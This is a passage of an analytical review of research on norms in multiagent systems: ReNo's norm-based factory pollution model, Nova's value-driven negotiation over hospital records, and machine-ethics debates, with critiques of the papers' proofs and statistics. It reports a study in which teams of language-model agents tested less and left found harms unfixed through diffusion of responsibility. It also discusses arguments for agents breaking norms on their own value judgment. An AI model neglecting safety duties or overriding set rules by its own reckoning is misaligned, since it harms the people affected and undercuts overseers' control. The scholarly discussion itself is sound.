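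In their example, two textile companies make protective equipment for a hospital, where demand may rise during an outbreak. CompanyNear is close to a city and CompanyFar is further away. Each commits to the hospital to produce at least 100 units. A regulator prohibits CompanyNear from letting pollution reach 60 parts per million (ppm), and CompanyFar from letting it reach 80. On each turn, a company can choose one of three actions:

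- a moderate run, which produces 50 to 100 units and adds 0.2 to 0.4 ppm of pollution per unit
- a larger run, which produces 80 to 120 units and adds 0.5 to 0.7 ppm per unit
- no production

ReNo first estimates how likely a company is to choose each action, given its norms. Suppose CompanyNear has made 40 of its 100 units and needs 60 more. A moderate run is equally likely to produce any amount from 50 to 100, so it meets the target with probability (100 − 60)/(100 − 50) = 0.8. A larger run always meets it, and producing nothing never does. For each action and norm, ReNo then calculates

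w^sat(action) / sum of w^sat over all the actions

where sat is the probability just described and w is a number set by the designer. A higher w makes actions that break the norm less likely. If w is 10, the commitment alone gives the moderate run a 36% chance, the larger run 58% and no production 6%. Agents in this model therefore sometimes break their norms.

When several norms apply, ReNo multiplies the fractions for each norm. Mahala and colleagues' proof that the results still add up to 1 is mistaken, because it treats a sum of products as a product of sums. For example, if two actions satisfy two norms equally well, each action receives ½ × ½ = ¼, and the total is only ½. Rescaling the numbers would easily fix this, and their software may already do so, since they mention turning the numbers into a probability distribution.

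ReNo multiplies the chance of choosing an action by the chance of each possible outcome. In practice, designers would estimate the outcome probabilities from past data, but Mahala and colleagues generated them at random for the experiments. The results below therefore demonstrate the method but don't predict how a real factory would perform. The model checker PRISM calculates the minimum probability that each requirement holds, and the target in both cases is 0.75.

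| Requirement | Design | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Produce 200 units within six steps, with pollution no higher than 70 ppm until then | Original norms | 0.69 |
| Same | CompanyNear commits to 200 units | 0.69 |
| Same | Both companies commit to 200 units | 0.75 |
| Throughout seven steps, any rise to 180 ppm must be followed by a fall to 100 ppm within five steps | Original norms and actions | 0.43 |
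| Same | New commitments and cleaner actions | 0.89 |

Changing the norms alone was just enough to meet the production requirement. If the stakeholders had instead accepted 140 units and up to 90 ppm, the original design would have met the requirement with certainty. A designer can use such results to show stakeholders what they'd have to give up.

Meeting the recovery requirement took more than new norms. In the revised design, each company commits to the regulator to bring pollution down to 40 ppm whenever it reaches 90. Each also gets a new, cleaner action that still produces 50 to 100 units but lowers pollution or leaves it unchanged. Mahala and colleagues introduced both changes together, so the rise from 0.43 to 0.89 doesn't isolate the effect of the commitments.

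They likely contributed nothing by themselves. In the original design as published, no action lowers pollution, so a company that promised to reduce it would have had no way to do so. The figure of 0.43 then seems to be the chance that pollution never reaches 180 ppm, not the chance of recovering once it does. This would also explain why the original design scores better, at 0.73, when the trigger is 240 ppm, which pollution reaches less often. However, Mahala and colleagues also report that pollution above 180 ppm is certain to fall to 100 within five steps, which doesn't fit this reading, but they do not specify which design they checked.

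ReNo does not model what happens between the parties after a violation. A later summary, *Toward a Normative Approach for Resilient Multiagent Systems* (Mahala, Kafali and colleagues, 2024), notes that a company that breaks the pollution rule may face fines or lose its permit. The experiments omit these sanctions, and no agent asks another to explain itself. In the 2023 paper, Mahala and colleagues suggest that a failure to recover in time could trigger a report to the stakeholders and a corrective action. This would connect recovery with accountability, but they have not built it.

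The calculations are feasible for small systems. For a system with 24 agents and 72 actions in total, an ordinary desktop computer took about 26 minutes to build the model and half a minute to check it. In the worst case, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Teams of language-model agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) does not build on Kafalı's papers, but it offers some indirect evidence on whether it helps to specify who is responsible for what among agents built from large language models. In the main experiment, single agents and teams of nine wrote software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The safety goal was to catch nearly all cases, which conflicted with a limit on cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software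 than for the single agent's, although the gap was small for two less capable models. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own subtasks, tested the whole system less often and were less likely to fix a harm they had found. Naming one agent as safety lead raised the share of cases caught by about 26 points over the ordinary team, averaged across models. A safety specification written by the coordinating agent raised it by about 15 points, apparently by making agents more cautious, and the two measures together raised it by about 32. Telling every programming agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. In a second task, recommending news articles, combining the two measures was again the most reliable remedy, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. All the models tested were Anthropic's. These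 results fit Kafalı's claim that a shared system should make responsibilities explicit, and they suggest that it matters whether a duty falls on one agent or on all of them. However, the safety lead could also change any file, and no other party had the role of calling it to account. The experiment therefore tested assigning a task together with the authority to carry it out, which is only part of what Kafalı means by a norm.

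## Privacy against national security: negotiating norms from values

*Desen* helps a designer refine norms once the stakeholders agree on their requirements. But stakeholders may disagree, as when a hospital wants to protect its patients' privacy and a government agency wants their records for an investigation. *Nova* (Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues, 2021) uses agents to negotiate norms for such conflicts, guided by the stakeholders' values, or what they care about.

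Kafalı and co-authors make their most explicit ethical claim in this paper. Aydoğan and colleagues write that Nova supports transparency and accountability, two principles of responsible AI taken from guidelines by a European Commission expert group. Transparency is supposed to come from a traceable record of the negotiation and from rules that explain each change an agent makes, and accountability from the norms.

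In the opening scenario, the hospital administration cares most about safety, its legal department about patient privacy, and the government agency about national security. The worked negotiation and the experiment don't include the legal department, and the administration takes on its concern for privacy.

### Trading norms

An offer in Nova is a set of norms. The parties take turns, and each can accept the latest offer, make a counteroffer or walk away. They have an agreement only if everyone accepts before the deadline. To make a counteroffer, an agent revises the norms it has just received, in one or more of these ways:

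- An actor revision changes who the norm applies to, for example from the whole agency to one officer.
- A proposition revision changes the antecedent or the consequent, for example by adding a condition.
- A type revision changes the kind of norm, for example from an authorization to a prohibition.

Aydoğan and colleagues illustrate this with a short exchange. Every norm in it has the hospital administration as its object and access to patient information as its consequent.

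| Party making the offer | Type | Subject | Antecedent | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Authorization | Government agency | None | Opening offer |
| Hospital | Prohibition | Government agency | None | Type |
| Agency | Authorization | Government agency | A national security case | Type, with a concession on the antecedent |
| Hospital | Authorization | Government officer | A national security case | Actor |

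The last norm is a compromise that neither side proposed at the start. It also shows that a single authorization provides little accountability. Once there is a case, the hospital is accountable to the officer if the records are unavailable, but nobody in the final agreement is accountable to the patient. The officer is not forbidden to look at records without a case or to share their contents. An offer could prohibit both, but the example and the experiment use only one norm at a time.

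### How values score a revision

Each agent uses an ontology that records which propositions promote or demote a value, and which of two propositions is better for that value. For example, written consent is better than verbal consent for privacy because it stays on record, but verbal consent is better for patient safety because it is easier to obtain in an emergency. The agents share the names of roles, propositions and values, but each keeps its preferences private.

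An agent also gives each value v a weight w(v). The weights are never negative and add up to 1. For each value, a revision scores

- +w(v) if the new offer is better for that value
- −w(v) if it is worse
- 0 otherwise

The agent adds up these scores and keeps only revisions with a positive total. Suppose the hospital gives privacy a weight of 0.6 and national security a weight of 0.4. These numbers are invented for illustration. Narrowing access from the whole agency to one officer is better for privacy and worse for security, so the hospital's score is

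0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2

If the agency has the opposite weights, the same revision scores −0.2. The agency wouldn't propose it as an improvement, but it might accept it as a concession.

The score depends on the direction of a change, not its size. Narrowing access from everyone to the agency also gives the hospital +0.2, although it shuts out far more people. To score a whole offer, the agent adds up the scores of the revisions that lead to it from the starting offer. If there are several routes, it uses the one with the highest total. Going from everyone to the agency and then to one officer therefore scores 0.4. If the ontology also listed a department within the agency, the hospital could take an extra step and score 0.6 for the same final norm. Whoever draws up the list of roles can therefore change what an agent prefers without changing its weights.

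The agent begins with offers that are many improving steps away from the starting offer, and settles for fewer steps as the deadline approaches. Among offers with that number of steps, it picks the highest-scoring one, and breaks ties by choosing the one most similar to the other side's latest offer. It accepts an offer that scores at least as well as the one it was about to make. The published formula for conceding multiplies the maximum number of steps by the current time divided by the deadline, so the number of steps falls only if the clock counts down.

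### Sixteen students against a hospital's agent

To test Nova, Aydoğan and colleagues recruited 16 computer science students to play the government agency, while software played the hospital. The students built their offers from drop-down menus and had five minutes to reach an agreement. The researchers randomly assigned them to two settings:

- In the challenging setting, seven students had to obtain access for the agency or one officer without any restrictions, such as consent or a warrant.
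- In the concession setting, nine students could settle for access by one officer who presented a national security case.

Each student negotiated once against Nova and once against a baseline agent. The baseline also started with its best offer, but it conceded one step per turn regardless of the time left, and chose at random among offers with the same number of steps. The students didn't know which agent was which, but they were all instructed to face Nova first, so practice, fatigue or a comparison with the first opponent may have affected the results.

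In the table, social welfare is the average of the two sides' scores for the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. Students rated the agreement out of 10, and collaboration and transparency out of 7. The effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference between the averages in standard deviations.

| Setting and measure | Nova | Baseline | Result of test | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging: social welfare | 0.50 | 0.28 | p = 0.08 | 1.07 |
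| Challenging: rounds | 8.71 | 11 | p = 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Challenging: user rating | 6.43 | 3.71 | Not significant | 0.71 |
| Challenging: collaboration | 4.50 | 3.21 | Not significant | 0.83 |
| Challenging: transparency | 4.86 | 4.71 | Not significant | 0.07 |
| Concession: social welfare | 0.50 | 0.33 | p = 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Concession: rounds | 8.56 | 9.78 | p = 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Concession: user rating | 7.78 | 4.56 | Significant | 1.09 |
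| Concession: collaboration | 4.78 | 3.33 | Significant | 0.82 |
| Concession: transparency | 4.78 | 4.00 | Significant | 0.48 |

Aydoğan and colleagues summarise this as reaching better agreements faster. Neither difference is significant at the usual 5% level, and the evidence on speed is weak. All the significant results come from nine people's ratings in one setting, and the paper reports no correction for making ten comparisons.

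Nova's advantage may come from reaching more agreements rather than better ones. Three students in each setting failed to reach a deal with the baseline. If those failures counted as zero, which the paper implies but doesn't state, the baseline's completed deals averaged about 0.49 in the challenging setting and 0.50 in the other. That nearly matches Nova's average, unless some of Nova's negotiations also failed. The negotiation records fit this reading, since students who faced the baseline often spent 10 to 15 rounds swapping authorizations and prohibitions and ended with a prohibition or no deal.

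A patient who doesn't want the government reading their file might be better off with a prohibition or a failed negotiation. The social welfare score covers only the hospital and the agency, so it leaves out the patient. It is also an average, so 0.50 could describe a fair compromise or a complete victory for one side.

The transparency score comes from students' ratings of one statement, "The opponent negotiated in a way that made sense to me." A high rating shows that students found the agent's moves intelligible, but not that they could have explained its strategy or identified its values, which the agent never disclosed. Aydoğan and colleagues suggest disclosure as future work. An agent can also be intelligible while bargaining for something unjust, so the rating is little evidence of whether it acts ethically. Traceable steps could still help an outsider investigate how the parties arrived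 at a bad norm, but the experiment didn't test this.

### One agent's dilemma or a whole system's rules

Nova belongs to a wider argument about machine ethics. In *From Machine Ethics to Internet Ethics*, Murukannaiah and Singh define ethics as being about the effects of one individual's actions on another, and call for a broader view of the field. *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) goes further and calls ethics "inherently a multiagent concern". This paper adapts its model of a sociotechnical system from *Revani*. Nova's co-authors Catholijn Jonker and Singh also worked on this paper, but Kafalı did not.

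They criticize research on a single agent in a moral dilemma, such as the trolley problem, in which someone must either let five people die or save them by killing one. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, dismiss surveys of opinion about such dilemmas as "little more than parlor games". They point out that driving schools teach pupils to keep their hands on the wheel and stay off the phone, but do not teach them to resolve grand dilemmas. Murukannaiah and colleagues add the empirical objection that people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas do not predict what they do in real ones.

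Chopra and Singh propose asking whether the system is ethical. When Jean Valjean steals bread to feed his sister's family in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, they fault the society that left only bad options and decline to judge Valjean. They define a system as ethical at a given time, relative to a set of values, if and only if its outcomes align with those values. A system that is ethical by its own values can therefore be unethical by another's.

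Because the definition concerns outcomes, following every norm is not enough. A manufacturer of driverless cars might listen to passengers' conversations to target advertisements, which could conflict with their privacy even if no norm forbids it. A lender's algorithm might also reject creditworthy Black applicants without using race as a criterion. In Chopra and Singh's version of this case, a regulator calls the lender to account, finds that the lender broke no rule and could not have known, and absolves it. The regulator can then close the loophole or require lenders to monitor their results and report every quarter.

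This is a good argument for looking beyond the individual agent, but Valjean still has to decide whether to steal the bread, however much French society is to blame.

Some researchers in AI and law want agents to be able to make that kind of decision, and to justify breaking a norm by appealing to the values the norm serves. In Britain, drivers must keep to the left, which promotes safety and keeps traffic moving. If a parked car blocks the lane, obeying the rule means waiting behind it indefinitely. When nothing is coming, crossing to the right is better than waiting, and also better than driving on the pavement, which endangers pedestrians. An agent that can compare the values at stake can work out when to break the rule and which way of breaking it does least harm. These researchers therefore object to barriers that make violations impossible. Bollards that keep cars out of a park, for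 example, would also keep out an ambulance.

Nova uses values to choose the norms, whereas these agents use values to decide whether to follow them. The two approaches can be combined. Chopra and Singh also leave agents free to deviate, and note that a system may later adopt a useful violation as its new rule. The main disagreement is about how much ethical reasoning each agent needs to do itself.

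The hospital case suggests that an agent needs to do some reasoning about values, and that others still have to check it. Suppose an officer fears an imminent attack and opens a patient's record before presenting a case, although the hospital has forbidden this. An agent that puts national security first will easily find a justification, and the hospital's agent, which puts privacy first, will probably reject it. Value-based reasoning gives the officer an explanation, but it can't determine whether the hospital should accept that explanation unless the two agree on how to rank the values. Researchers have proposed inferring acceptable rankings from court decisions and from stories with a moral, but this can yield several rankings, and courts have changed their views on values before.

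### Who chooses the values

In Nova, a value that is missing from the ontology cannot affect any score. For example, if nobody lists patients' trust in their doctors, an agent will ignore the damage that government access might do to that trust. The experiment didn't test whether an agent can represent what a person really values, because the researchers assigned the students their preferences in writing.

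Those preferences are hard to find out. Murukannaiah and colleagues expect direct questions to fail and want agents to learn from what people do. They also warn that preferences depend on context. In their example, Charlie, who is visually impaired, wants an agent to share pictures of the surroundings with friends when travelling alone, but does not need to give up that privacy when a trusted friend is there. Nova's fixed weights would not reflect this difference unless someone set them separately for each situation.

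The problem extends beyond Nova. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) reviews 281 papers from computational linguistics and finds recurring disconnects between what researchers align, for whom, by which methods and on what normative grounds.

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, propose a more inclusive way to write the rules. Their process has five stages:

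1. Developers specify what the agent can perceive and do.
2. Ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users turn broad principles into specific rules.
3. Formal tools check the rules for problems such as conflicts and gaps.
4. Developers build the rules into the agent's training and its controls during use.
5. They verify that the agent complies.

The main example is a care robot for people with mild impairments. One rule requires the robot to call for emergency support within four minutes if it finds someone on the floor, unless that person does not assent. This respects autonomy, but an unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would leave them without help. A formal check exposed the problem. The revised rule blocks the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent, so the robot must also be able to tell whether someone is responsive.

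The check found this fault because the rule makers had specified that the robot must be able to summon help. Like Nova's scoring, the check depends on someone thinking of the relevant concern beforehand. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know when a set of rules is sufficient. They also leave conflicts between values as an open problem and call for ways to help stakeholders negotiate an agreed ranking. Nova does only part of this, since its agents agree on a norm but keep their rankings private.

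The two approaches also treat failure to agree differently. Calinescu and colleagues see cancelling an agent because stakeholders cannot agree on its requirements as a good outcome, since it keeps a system that might violate people's norms from being deployed. In Nova's experiment, a failed negotiation counts as a poor result, although reaching no agreement on access to medical records may sometimes be right.

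### Who is missing from the agreement

Aydoğan and colleagues say that Nova achieves mutually acceptable outcomes through the equal participation of all agents, but the patients, whose records are at stake, have no agent in the experiment. The hospital defends their privacy only as far as its own weights and the approaching deadline allow. In Murukannaiah and colleagues' terms, patients are stakeholders but generally not "principals", the participants who make decisions in the system.

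The negotiation protocol allows more than two parties, so a designer could add an agent for patients. Since every party must accept the final offer, that agent could veto a deal made at patients' expense, but adding it could also make deadlock more common. Aydoğan and colleagues leave negotiations with more than two agents to future work.

Without such a veto, an agreed norm can be unjust. In the challenging setting, students succeeded if they got the hospital to let the government see any patient's data without consent or a warrant. Both sides could accept that norm, follow it and rate the negotiation as transparent. Work on language models can run into a similar difficulty. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains pairs of agents with opposing values to reach a joint plan, and an automated judge checks whether both explicitly consent to the same plan. The plan may still affect people outside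 the pair who haven't consented to it.

In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) treat agreement as something a system has to maintain. A system is in equilibrium when its norms align with its members' values, but this may not last, because members come and go, values change, and new technology or laws alter the norms. They propose measuring misalignment, including between a minority's values and the majority's, and using the results to prompt revisions. In one example, a patient with lung disease works among people who don't wear masks. The workplace average might look fine while the patient remains at risk, so they want the measures to account for diversity. They also want the process of choosing new norms to be fair and hard to manipulate. The paper is a research agenda and reports no results.

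Their proposal would make it easier to notice when an agreed norm no longer suits the people it governs. But Ajmeri and colleagues also allow a system to be guided toward equilibrium by changing its members' values. They want this to respect autonomy and pluralism, and they accept that disobedience can be desirable. Even so, patients who grew used to government access might stop objecting, and the measured misalignment would fall without the norm becoming fairer. And if only the hospital and the agency counted as members, the system could be in equilibrium while every patient objected.
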